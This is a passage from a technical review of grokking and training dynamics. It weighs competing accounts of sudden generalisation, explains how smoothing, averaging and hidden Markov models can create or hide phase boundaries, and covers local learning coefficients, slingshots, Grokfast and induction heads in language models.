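Restricted loss may have missed earlier progress. To compare two parities, a network could first work out whether each number is odd and then combine the results, and the checkerboard would appear only after the second step. Lin and Wang do not report a measure of the two separate parities, so their results do not show whether a circuit was forming piece by piece during the plateau or whether there was very little progress of this kind.

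The response to pulses did change early, but it isn't a practical substitute because measuring it for one run took thousands of branches, each trained until it generalised. The pulses act on weight decay and not directly on a circuit, so they show that weight decay influences the timing of the jump, but not that the growth measured by restricted loss causes the jump.

### The layout of the training set

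Gu and colleagues object that research on progress measures overemphasises weight decay. They argue that minimising the weight-decay penalty only makes the embeddings more uniform, and that whether the network then generalises, and how far, depends on which examples it has seen.

They tested this with addition modulo 97. When they trained on a random 30% of the table, the network reached 100% test accuracy. They then removed either a square block or a strip of rows from the table and trained on 30% of what was left. This reduced both the coverage of the table and the number of training pairs, which one can calculate from their description:

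| Removed from the table | Training pairs | Highest test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both numbers from 0 to 40 | 2,318 | 84.5% |
| Pairs with both numbers from 0 to 50 | 2,042 | 77.4% |
| Pairs with both numbers from 0 to 60 | 1,706 | 57.3% |
| Pairs with first number from 0 to 40 | 1,630 | 89.9% |
| Pairs with first number from 0 to 50 | 1,339 | 80.1% |
| Pairs with first number from 0 to 60 | 1,048 | 33.3% |

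The number of pairs doesn't fully explain the results, since the network reached 89.9% with 1,630 pairs but only 57.3% with 1,706 pairs in a different arrangement. One possible reason is that a + b equals b + a. When only the first number is restricted, the training set can still contain the reverse of most missing pairs, but restricting both numbers removes the reversed pairs too.

Gu and colleagues are right that weight decay is not enough. Ungrokking also supports this, since the network loses its ability to generalise when only the training data change. Minimising the weight penalty alone would set every weight to zero, leaving the network with perfectly uniform embeddings and unable to add.

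This doesn't refute the account of Nanda and colleagues, because in that account the circuit has to fit the training data as well as have small weights. The parity-matching runs also show that the two pressures act together during the plateau, since the weights stayed the same total size only because the training loss kept rebuilding them.

Gu and colleagues' alternative explanation is less convincing. They argue that a test pair must lie close enough on the table to training pairs with the same answer. But the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, without any information about which ones are neighbours. Multiplying every number by 37 modulo 97 keeps correct sums correct, but turns the missing square into a scattered pattern with training pairs close to every gap. The two versions are equivalent for the network, so it should do equally well on both, and distance in the usual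 order of the numbers can't be what limits it.

Their proposed measure, the average distance between the embeddings of successive numbers, has the same problem. In addition modulo p, successive numbers at frequency k on a circle of radius r are 2r sin(πk/p) apart. When p is 113, this distance is 0.06r at frequency 1 and almost 2r at frequency 56, although a network can add equally well with either frequency. Gu and colleagues also found that the measure changed at the same time as test loss, not before it. In transformers with more layers, the measure kept falling while test accuracy fluctuated widely. It is therefore a worse early measure than restricted loss, at least in modular addition.

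### A transition that sharpens with size

Circuit efficiency explains why a network eventually prefers to generalise. Physicists have proposed two further accounts of why the change is abrupt.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether grokking sharpens with size as a phase transition should. Their measure of size is the modulus p, and they varied the share of the table used for training. For each trained network, they measured how strongly the hidden activations on unseen pairs were concentrated in a few directions. This order parameter is

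m = log(variation along the five largest directions / variation along all the others).

Researchers trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition with 13 moduli from 53 to 251, ten different shares of the data used for training, and 50 random starts for each combination. As the modulus grew, the change from low to high concentration happened over a narrower range of training shares. In a second experiment, they used six moduli up to 397 and focused on training shares between 36% and 46%.

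To locate a common boundary, they computed a quantity called a Binder cumulant from the values of m across random starts:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets denote averages. It describes the shape of the spread between runs. In a phase transition, the curves of U for systems of different sizes should cross at about the same point. Here they crossed near a training share of 39% in the first experiment and 42% in the second.

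Bi and colleagues also checked the spread between runs, which keeps growing with system size at a phase transition but levels off in a gradual change. A curve that kept growing fitted the peaks in this spread better than one that levelled off, by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a score for comparing fitted curves. If each of the six moduli supplied one data point, the squared errors of the curve that levelled off were about 16 times as large. This clearly supports a phase transition, but only against one form of gradual change and over less than a tenfold range of sizes.

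The boundary is also unlikely to be in the same place in every setting. Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer generalised immediately from 20% of the table modulo 401, whereas Bi and colleagues found their boundary at 40% for similar moduli. The different architecture and the use of concentration instead of accuracy might explain this gap. Mohamadi and colleagues' theorem also implies that the share needed can shrink as the modulus grows.

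Bi and colleagues averaged their measurements over the last part of training, so their results concern whether a network ends up in an organised state and do not explain how long it stays on the plateau.

### Escape driven by noise

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) attributes the plateau to a metastable state, which a system can leave only by crossing a barrier, even though a better state exists on the other side. In this account, the network stays stuck until random noise in training pushes it across.

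The noise comes from training on small random batches. It acts like a temperature T that is proportional to the learning rate η divided by the batch size B. For a barrier of height E, the average waiting time τ follows

ln τ = constant + E/T.

The logarithm of the wait should therefore grow in proportion to B/η.

Ersoy and Wiesner tested this in networks whose layers only compute weighted sums, with 170 weights and two features to learn. From random starting weights, such a network learned both features in about ten epochs. To trap it, they first trained it with weight decay so strong that it could represent only one feature, then reduced the weight decay. It abruptly learned the missing feature about 5,500 epochs later.

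They varied the learning rate over five values and found that the logarithm of the waiting time followed the predicted line with an R² of 0.991. This is not decisive evidence of a barrier, because a waiting time that doubled whenever the learning rate halved, with no barrier involved, would give an R² of 0.91 at the same five values.

In most of these experiments, training and test error did not separate as they do in grokking. A gap appeared when Ersoy and Wiesner trained on only 25 examples, and it narrowed suddenly after about 1,500 epochs. But they list a batch size of 64 for this experiment. Unless they drew examples with replacement, every batch would have contained the whole training set, so there would have been no batch noise to push the network over a barrier.

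### A test with batch size

The most direct way to distinguish the two accounts is to vary the batch size in an ordinary grokking task and keep everything else fixed. If noise drives the escape, the delay should grow exponentially with batch size. For example, if the barrier multiplies the wait by 10 with batches of 64, it should multiply it by 100 with batches of 128 and by 10,000 with batches of 256. If the change is instead a finite-size transition, there is no reason to expect this growth, but the change must sharpen as the modulus grows, whatever the batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner propose varying the batch size in existing grokking tasks, but they varied only the learning rate in their own test of the formula.

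Both accounts could still be partly right, because metastable states are typical of first-order phase transitions. Near such a transition, some runs should be trapped while others have escaped, giving two separate clusters of results. Bi and colleagues looked for these clusters and found only one, but another of their indicators pointed towards a first-order transition, so they leave the question open.

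The main run of Nanda and colleagues is already an extreme version of the batch-size test, because every update used the entire training set. There was no batch noise, so T was zero. According to the formula, the network should never have escaped, but it generalised after about 10,000 epochs. The networks in all three of Lin and Wang's weight-decay tasks also generalised with full-batch training.

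Other disturbances could also push a network out of a metastable state. Rounding errors changed the final frequencies in 575-lab's runs, but they are tiny, and the wait for an escape grows exponentially as noise gets weaker. Some optimisers produce sudden spikes in the loss that could trigger an escape, but Nanda and colleagues found that many of their one-layer networks grokked without such spikes.

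If networks escaped the plateau through noise, a progress measure would also have little to detect. A network that depends on a chance update to escape is no closer to escaping after 5,000 epochs than after 500, much like the random search that Barak and colleagues ruled out for sparse parity. In the full-batch addition run, excluded loss rose steadily during the plateau, which fits gradual change under weight decay much better. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that the name "grokking" may cover several mechanisms. Noise might then explain some plateaus in small-batch training, but batch noise can't explain the plateau for which Nanda and colleagues designed their measures.

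## Finding phases in noisy training curves

Nanda and colleagues' addition run gave unusually clean curves because every update used the whole training set and the losses covered the whole addition table. Most training curves fluctuate more, and researchers often smooth them before looking for phases, replacing each point with an estimate based on nearby points. Smoothing can reveal a plateau hidden by noise, but it can also move a jump to the wrong time or produce phases that never happened.

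### Where the noise comes from

Much of the noise comes from random batches, because the training loss recorded at each step depends on which examples are in the current batch. A batch four times as large halves this noise.

Estimating a measure from a sample adds more noise. If a network's true accuracy is 50%, a test on 100 examples is typically off by 5 percentage points, and a test on 1,600 examples by 1.25. Some measures also involve randomly sampling the weights, which makes them noisy even on a fixed set of examples.

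Sparse checkpoints hide what happens between them, although they add no noise. With one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a researcher can only place a jump within a 1,000-step window, and a spike that lasts 50 steps has only a one in 20 chance of showing up.

Fluctuations in a training curve can come from measurement error or from real changes in the network, since random batches push the weights back and forth and may leave the network slightly worse at one step than at the next. Measuring the same checkpoint twice, with different random samples, separates the two cases. If the two values differ as much as those of neighbouring checkpoints do, the fluctuation is measurement error and averaging is reasonable. If they agree, averaging hides a real change in the network.

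### What smoothing does to a jump

The simplest method is a moving average. A centred one uses the m points on either side of point t:

s_t = (x_(t−m) + … + x_t + … + x_(t+m)) / (2m + 1)

A trailing average uses only point t and the points before it. An exponential moving average also looks only backwards, but gives older points less and less weight:

s_t = βs_(t−1) + (1 − β)x_t,

where β is between 0 and 1, and a larger β gives a smoother curve.

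Averaging n independent points divides the noise by √n, so averaging 16 points cuts noise of 0.20 to 0.05. If each point instead has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, the same average only cuts the noise to about 0.13.

The drawback of a 16-point average is that it spreads a sudden jump over 16 points. The table shows how each method changes a noiseless curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at point 100. β is set to 0.88 so that the exponential average removes as much noise as the others. The centred window takes eight points before t and seven after it, because an even number of points can't be exactly centred.

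| Method | Value at point 99 | Reaches 0.5 | Reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0 | point 100 | point 100 |
| Trailing average | 0 | point 107 | point 114 |
| Exponential average | 0 | point 105 | point 118 |
| Centred average | 0.44 | point 100 | point 107 |

The two backward-looking averages show the jump later than it occurs. The centred average places the middle of the jump correctly, but it begins to rise at point 93, seven points before the jump. Each step of this rise is about 0.06, slightly more than the remaining noise of 0.05, so the rise would look like real early progress.

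Smoothing is a particular danger for progress measures, which have to be smoother than the visible score and move before it. A centred average of test accuracy meets both conditions when plotted against the unsmoothed accuracy, even though it is computed from test accuracy alone. A researcher who claims that a measure moves early should therefore smooth both curves in the same way, or use only past points for the measure.

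A Gaussian-process fit is a more flexible method. It assumes that the true curve has similar values at nearby times and that this similarity fades as the times get further apart, at a rate set by the length scale. From the measured points and an estimate of their noise, it computes the most probable curve and a margin of error around it. Each fitted value is in effect a weighted average of the measured points, in which nearby points count most. The fitted curve is easy to differentiate, which helps in finding where it levels off. But each fitted value depends on later points as well as earlier ones, so this method also makes part of a sudden jump appear before it happened.

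### Cycles made by averaging

Smoothing can make pure noise look like a series of phases. Neighbouring 16-point averages share 15 of their points, so their correlation is 15/16 even if the points are independent. As a result, the averages rise and fall slowly. Normally distributed noise crosses its mean about every two points, but its 16-point average does so about every nine, so a full rise and fall takes about 18 points. This is the Slutsky–Yule effect, which the statisticians Eugen Slutsky and Udny Yule described in the 1920s. The length of the apparent cycles depends on the window, not on the process behind the data.

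Smoothed noise can produce false phase boundaries when researchers define a boundary as a place where the smoothed curve levels off. For example, if bell-shaped weights reduce pure noise by a factor of four, the slope of the smoothed curve is zero about every 12 points. A run with 200 checkpoints would then contain about 17 apparent boundaries.

False boundaries are most likely where the measure is barely changing, because noise can't bring the slope to zero while the curve is climbing steeply.

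### The local learning coefficient

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) used smoothed curves of the local learning coefficient (LLC) to divide training into phases without knowing in advance what the network would learn. The LLC estimates how many directions in weight space matter to the loss near the current weights. When the LLC is low, the weights can change in many ways without making the loss worse.

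The exact definition concerns weights w* at a local minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1),

where c is a constant, λ is the LLC, and m is a second geometric quantity. In simple cases m is 1 and the logarithm disappears.

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the weights with loss below ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. When the loss is a sum of such terms in different weights, their LLCs add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to the LLC.

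The LLC does not measure curvature. The loss 100w² has a hundred times the curvature of w², but both have an LLC of 1/2 because the interval of w where the loss is below ε shrinks in proportion to √ε in each case.

Nobody can compute this volume for a real network, so Hoogland and colleagues use an estimator by Lau and colleagues. Starting from the weights w* of a checkpoint, a sampler takes many small steps. Each step follows the gradient downhill, adds random noise, and pulls the weights slightly back towards w*. The estimate is

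λ̂ = nβ (average loss during sampling − loss at w*),

where nβ sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss (this β is unrelated to the one used in smoothing). If the weights have a lot of freedom, the sampler easily finds other weights with low loss, so the average rises little and the estimate is low. In a simple bowl with d directions, a sampler without the pull raises the loss by d/2 divided by nβ on average, so the formula gives d/2, as it should.

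For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 21.7, so every 0.1 of extra loss during sampling adds about 2.2 to the estimate. They ran 20 separate samplers for 200 steps at each checkpoint, which took about 200 GPU hours in total.

They also restarted the random-number generator at each checkpoint, so the samplers received the same noise and batches every time. This smooths the curve without averaging neighbouring points, so nothing moves in time. Errors shared by all checkpoints cancel when the checkpoints are compared, though each estimate is no more accurate than before.

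The definition applies only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The estimates were still stable when the pull towards w* was strong enough, but Hoogland and colleagues say the reason is an open question.

### Dividing a run where the LLC levels off

The reason for looking at plateaus in the LLC comes from Bayesian statistics, where one asks which weights are most plausible given n examples. A region of weights with loss ℓ and LLC λ has a cost of about

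nℓ + λ log n,

and the region with the lowest cost wins. With few examples, the second term favours simple solutions. With many, the first favours accurate ones. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. The simpler region wins until n reaches about 9,100, and then the more accurate one suddenly takes over.

Neural networks don't learn by Bayesian updating, so this is only an analogy. The analogy suggests that training might pass through a series of fairly stable solutions, with the LLC levelling off at each one and changing between them.

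Hoogland and colleagues find the pauses by lightly smoothing the LLC curve with a Gaussian process and computing its slope against the logarithm of training time. They place a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero or its absolute value reaches a local minimum below a chosen tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because a rising curve may pause without becoming completely flat.

They use logarithmic time because the LLC changes more slowly late in training. The slope against log t is t times the slope against t, so a slope of exactly zero is zero on both scales, and the choice matters only for slopes that are close to zero. The same change per step gives a slope ten times as large at step 10,000 as at step 1,000, so a slow drift late in training is less likely to be mistaken for a pause.

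The language model is a two-layer transformer with about three million weights and only attention layers, trained on ordinary text for 50,000 steps. The procedure divided its training into five phases:

| Phase | Ends at step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of several tokens, and the use of position |
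| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Attention to the previous token |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads, which copy from earlier in the text |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

Hoogland and colleagues worked out the last column afterwards from separate measurements, not from the LLC. For example, they compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies of token pairs and found the closest match around step 900, where LM1 ends. They also set the model's position information to zero at each checkpoint, which made almost no difference until the end of LM1 but raised the loss after that.

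They applied the same procedure to a small transformer that has to infer a linear formula from examples in its input. The transformer also went through five phases, ending at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000, 320,000 and 500,000. The loss curve clearly shows only the first two boundaries. During the third and fourth phases, the loss fell by only 0.12 in total, while the LLC fell by 56. In those phases, the model also became worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many of the weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. These zero weights may explain part of the fall in the LLC, since they make the output insensitive to many other weights.

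### How firm the boundaries are

Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the boundaries: checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further judgement, but different choices could give different phases.

The early phases reappeared when the researchers repeated the training. In five language-model runs with different starting weights and batches, the first four phases appeared in the LLC every time. The regression model went through all five phases in each of its five runs. The repeated language-model estimates used fewer samplers and were presumably noisier, which makes the agreement more convincing.

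The phases are less clear at the end of language-model training. In three of the five runs, LM5 split into two further phases. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the split because the late LLC estimates are very noisy. In the table, the LLC rises about eight times as fast per unit of logarithmic time in LM4 as in LM5, so noise could much more easily produce a false pause in LM5.

Small changes in the LLC need similar caution. For the regression model, LLC estimates from repeated sampling with different random numbers had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training, while the LLC rose by only 3.56 over the whole last phase. Using the same random numbers at every checkpoint should make comparisons between checkpoints more precise than this suggests, but it is unclear by how much.

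Hoogland and colleagues also compared the LLC with a more traditional measure, the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss in every direction. From its trace (the total curvature) and largest eigenvalues, they found only one of the regression model's four boundaries. From about step 20,000, the curvature was already falling while the LLC was still rising. They explain that the few most sharply curved directions dominate these statistics, whereas the LLC also responds to directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

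Missing one of these four boundaries is a failure only if the boundary is real, and the boundaries were themselves defined using the LLC. The stronger argument for the LLC is that other changes in the network happened in the same phases. The comparison covers only the regression model, so it doesn't show how well the Hessian would work for models trained on text.

Unlike restricted loss, the LLC requires no knowledge of the network's algorithm, but it doesn't identify what changed. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and they have not shown that changes in the LLC cause changes in the network, or the reverse.

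### Segmentation with a hidden Markov model

Another way to find phases is to fit a statistical model that assumes they exist. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model, which treats training as always being in one of a few states that can't be observed directly. At each checkpoint, training stays in its current state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state produces measurements scattered around its own typical values. Fitting the model gives the sequence of states that best explains the measurements, so the curves don't need to be smoothed first.

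Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks on addition modulo 113, repeating the set-up of Nanda and colleagues with different random seeds. They computed 14 general properties of the weights, such as their total size, average and spread, and fitted one model to the runs together. Adding states always improves the fit to the training runs, so they chose the number of states using a score that penalises extra states, computed on the 20% of runs they had held back.

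The result is a map of the routes training can take. All the addition runs began in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. Some went there directly, others passed through state 2, and a few went through state 5 and then state 2. In the three example runs that Hu and colleagues present, the shorter a run's route, the sooner it generalised.

When training left state 1, the total size of the weights fell by different amounts on different routes. It fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct route, and by 0.59 or 2.08 on routes where generalisation was slower. Hu and colleagues connect this to the middle range of weight sizes in *Omnigrok*, where test loss is low.

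They call a state a detour if some runs generalise without visiting it and runs that spend more time in it tend to generalise later. To test the second condition, they used the share of each run's checkpoints in each state to predict when the run would generalise. The predictions were very accurate for modular addition (R² = 0.977).

This number is less impressive than it looks, because if a run has a fixed length and generalises on entering state 3, the share of checkpoints outside state 3 is almost the same thing as the time of generalisation. Hu and colleagues say they are not forecasting, since the shares come from the complete run. The differences between the routes are more informative.

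The map also depends on how one trains the network, so the task alone does not determine the phases of a run. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size, and used smaller batches, the addition networks learned about 30 times faster and all followed a single route. In the opposite experiment, they removed two stabilising features from an image classifier, and its training, which had followed one route, split into a fast branch and a slow one. Runs on the fast branch reached the target accuracy after about 3,500 steps on average, and runs on the slow branch after about 7,300.

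A hidden Markov model will also divide a process that has no distinct phases. Hu and colleagues describe the training of the unmodified image classifier as smooth, and its weights spread out further in each transition, but the hidden Markov model still divided the run into a chain of states. It can also miss a visible change, as in the addition task, where state 1 covers both the randomly initialised network and the moment when it memorises its training data. A list of states is therefore evidence of phases only once one has checked that something different happens in each.

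### When the fluctuations carry the information

Smoothing assumes that the fluctuations are a nuisance. In some runs they may be the most informative part of the curve.

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, tried to predict from the first 400 steps whether a network would generalise by step 10,000. They trained two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic and permutations, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each run, they removed the slow trend from the early training loss and measured the energy of what remained, which is the sum of its squared values. They say they used a low-pass filter, but removing a slow trend takes a high-pass filter. A moving average would have erased most of the fluctuations they measured.

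By default, every update used the whole training set, so the oscillations must have come from the way the optimiser moved through the loss landscape, not from batch noise.

The main evidence is a visual comparison of two heat maps, one of early oscillation energy and one of final accuracy. Notsawo and colleagues point out that the patterns look similar, but the comparison doesn't measure a hit rate or false-alarm rate. The relationship also fails at high learning rates, which increase the oscillations without leading to generalisation. Both maps plot learning rate against weight decay, so these two settings may explain the similarity. To show that the oscillations add predictive information, one would have to compare runs with identical settings and different random seeds. Notsawo and colleagues also count every run that generalises as grokking, so their method doesn't predict how long the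 delay will be.

Much larger fluctuations can appear late in training. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on modular division without weight decay. The networks fitted their training data by about step 300, and the weights of the last layer then grew rapidly until the training loss spiked. The growth then stopped, and the cycle began again. The network's internal features hardly changed while these weights grew, but changed quickly around each spike, often as test accuracy rose. In these runs, grokking almost always coincided with the start of such a cycle, called a slingshot.

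Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots with Adam and similar optimisers, but not with plain gradient descent. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so the steps stay large even when the gradients are tiny. In simplified form, the step for a gradient g is

μg / (|g| + ε),

where μ is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If g is 10⁻⁷ and ε is 10⁻⁸, the step is 91% of its full size. If ε is 10⁻⁵, it is only 1%.

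When Thilak and colleagues increased ε, the slingshots became rarer. At ε = 10⁻⁵ there were none, and the network had still not generalised after 500,000 updates. This fits the idea that the spikes help networks to generalise. But late gradients are small, so a larger ε also makes all late learning much slower, and the network may not have had enough time. Nanda and colleagues saw many networks generalise without such spikes when they used weight decay, so the spikes can't be necessary in general.

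Smoothing a curve or plotting only some of its points can also hide spikes. In a 16-point average, a one-point spike of height 1 becomes a bump of height 0.06. In one informal replication of grokking, a researcher compared several activation functions (the rules by which neurons turn inputs into outputs) and at first plotted only some of the epochs. When the researcher plotted all of them at a reader's suggestion, very large spikes appeared in the curve for one of the functions. When the researcher then raised the learning rate fivefold, the spikes vanished and the network converged faster, which is further evidence that a network does not need them.

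### Filtering the gradients

Smoothing a curve changes only the picture of a finished run. One can also apply an exponential moving average to the gradients during training, which changes the run itself. *Grokfast* (2024) does this to speed up grokking. At each step it updates a running average h of the gradients g and adds a multiple of it to the current gradient:

h_t = αh_(t−1) + (1 − α)g_t

new gradient = g_t + c h_t

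With α = 0.98 and c = 2, a gradient that keeps pointing the same way eventually triples, while one that reverses at every step changes in size by only 2%. The method therefore strengthens slow, persistent changes more than rapid fluctuations. The paper reports that networks generalise much earlier as a result.

This would make sense if a weak but steady gradient signal produces the general solution, as in the sparse parity proofs, where a small drift eventually outweighs the noise. Gradient filtering is an intervention on training, like changing the weight decay, so if it makes the jump come sooner, a progress measure for the run should also advance faster. Smoothing the loss curve can't test this.

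### Checking a phase boundary

The easiest check is to change the amount of smoothing. False boundaries move when the window changes, while a real boundary should stay at roughly the same step, although it may disappear if the window becomes too wide. In the example with bell-shaped weights, doubling the window's width increases the average distance between false boundaries from about 12 points to about 23. The Fourier concentration alarm in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* failed a similar check because its lead time depended almost entirely on the length of its baseline window.

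Repeating the run with other random seeds takes more compute but is more informative. Hu and colleagues recommend many seeds, partly because unusual runs can be the most revealing, such as the few addition networks that generalised much sooner than the rest. One should look for phase boundaries in each run separately before combining them, because averaging over runs is another form of smoothing and can hide a boundary just as well, as can averaging over examples. If ten networks each jump abruptly, but at different times between epochs 8,000 and 12,000, their average accuracy climbs gradually for 4,000 epochs.

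It also helps to test how many boundaries the procedure finds in curves that have none. These surrogate curves are artificial, with the same overall trend as the real curve and noise of the same size and correlation, but no pauses. If the procedure finds four boundaries in the real curve and usually finds three or four in the surrogates, the four are little evidence of real phases. The procedure that Hoogland and colleagues describe doesn't include this test, which would be especially useful for LM5.

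They did make this kind of comparison for another pattern. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the model's embeddings of text positions and found regular, looping curves. A random walk produces similar curves, so the loops alone prove nothing. But the first direction would account for about 61% of the variation in a random walk, whereas it accounted for 94.2% in the embeddings by step 6,400.

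The blog post *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, which summarises the paper of the same title by Notsawo and colleagues, reports that two directions account for more than 98% of the variation in the weights during training, and suggests that training takes place in a space of few dimensions. In the same baseline, a long random walk, two directions would already account for about 76% of the variation, so the finding is less remarkable than it sounds.

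The most convincing check is to find a change inside the network at the same point in training, using a method that does not rely on the smoothed curve. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) gives an example from a model that learns to predict line breaks, which requires counting characters. Early in training, ablating the part of the activations that holds the character count had no effect. As the geometric structure for counting formed, the same ablation increasingly damaged the predictions.

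It is best to choose such a test before looking at the boundaries, because among several dozen measurements, at least one will probably change near any given step by chance. Ablating position information in the language model provides good evidence because it had almost no effect before the boundary and a clear effect after it. In the line-break model the effect grew gradually, so the ablation confirms that the network changed over that stretch of training but doesn't identify a step at which a new phase began.

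## Transitions hidden inside the smooth loss of language models

The training loss of language models usually falls smoothly, and researchers look for sudden changes that the curve hides. In grokking, they look for gradual changes beneath a visible curve that jumps.

### How jumps add up to a smooth curve

A language model's loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, and different tokens depend on different skills. Suppose the tokens fall into five equal groups, each depending on one skill. A group's loss stays at 4 until the model begins to learn its skill, then drops to 2 over the next 1,000 steps. The model learns the skills one after another:

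| Step | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Group E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Each group's loss is flat for four-fifths of the run, but the average loss falls in a straight line. If each skill took only ten steps to learn, the average would be a staircase with five drops of 0.4. With 500 skills, each drop would be 0.004, which would disappear in the noise from random batches.

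Real loss curves fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and the same argument can explain this shape. If the model learns equally important skills at steps 100, 200, 400, 800 and so on, the average loss falls by the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles.

However, a smooth average doesn't show that there are hidden jumps, because the last column of the table would be the same if all five groups had improved together at a steady rate. To tell the two cases apart, one has to look at each group separately.

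Averaging can also hide changes that cancel. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured this in models with 14 to 472 million weights. They compared each token's loss at step t with its loss at step 2t and computed

D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / (sum of the sizes of the changes).

If half the tokens improve by 0.50 and the other half get worse by 0.45, the average improves by only 0.025 and D is about 0.95. Early in training, the loss of these models abruptly starts to fall more slowly. During this slowdown, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, while the average size of a token's change only fell from 0.75 to 0.5. The average loss was then improving about 15 times more slowly, mostly because changes on different tokens cancelled out. The loss on individual tokens was still changing a great deal, but these figures don't show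 that it changed suddenly.

### Induction heads

One transition is large enough to be visible in the average loss. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced it to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely.

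This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each token. The second, the induction head, uses this information to find and attend to a token that followed an earlier "Mrs", and raises that token's probability as the next output. The pair can do this for any tokens, including combinations that did not appear in the model's training data.

Olsson and colleagues scored each attention head by giving the model a repeating sequence of random tokens, for which knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help. The prefix-matching score measures how much attention the head pays to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared. They also measured how much the model benefits from having more preceding text, by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th.

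This benefit was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, where it stayed. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump, where it briefly fell more steeply than before. For the large models, this window was 1 or 2% of training. Hoogland and colleagues' small language model also learned induction heads in a distinct phase.

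Predictions of some tokens got worse in the process. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". These worse predictions partly cancelled the gains, so the bump in the average loss shows only the net change.

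There is also causal evidence, at least for small models. One-layer models can't form induction heads, and they show no bump. Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that a single head could combine information about a token and the one before it. One-layer models then learned to benefit from longer texts, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than usual. Grokking research often lacks this kind of test, which interferes with a circuit while it is forming. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all the benefit of longer texts.

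For their largest models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and only about 15 checkpoints. They point out that something else could have caused both changes, such as the model learning to combine its layers, which would help many mechanisms at once.

The prefix-matching score also gives no early signal, since it rises at the same time as the ability it explains. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar score, induction strength, as a common progress measure. Induction strength is a head's attention to the correct label in the text minus its attention to the incorrect one. In that paper's experiment too, the induction heads emerged as the loss dropped.

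Later work attributes a narrower ability to induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave each model ten input-output pairs as examples of a task, then tested it on a new input. Performance depended mainly on function-vector heads, which encode a compact description of the task. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads reduced performance about as much as ablating random heads, as long as the function-vector heads were left intact.

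Induction heads did matter more for the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, so the two studies are consistent. They measured different abilities, both of which researchers call "in-context learning". Yin and Steinhardt also found that some function-vector heads start out as induction heads. The induction score of such a head falls as its role changes, so someone who tracked only that score would think the model was getting worse.

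### Splitting the loss by token and direction

Olsson and colleagues knew which ability to measure, whereas Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for transitions without choosing an ability first. They track the loss of each token separately. Since one token may depend on several skills, they also divide each token's loss according to how the weights moved. They call the method Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

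The researchers first choose a set of directions in weight space. At regular intervals during training, they find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, ignoring the directions they already have. This gives a few dozen directions, all at right angles to one another.

They then work out how much each direction contributed to each token's loss. Between two checkpoints, the contribution of direction b to the loss of token x is approximately

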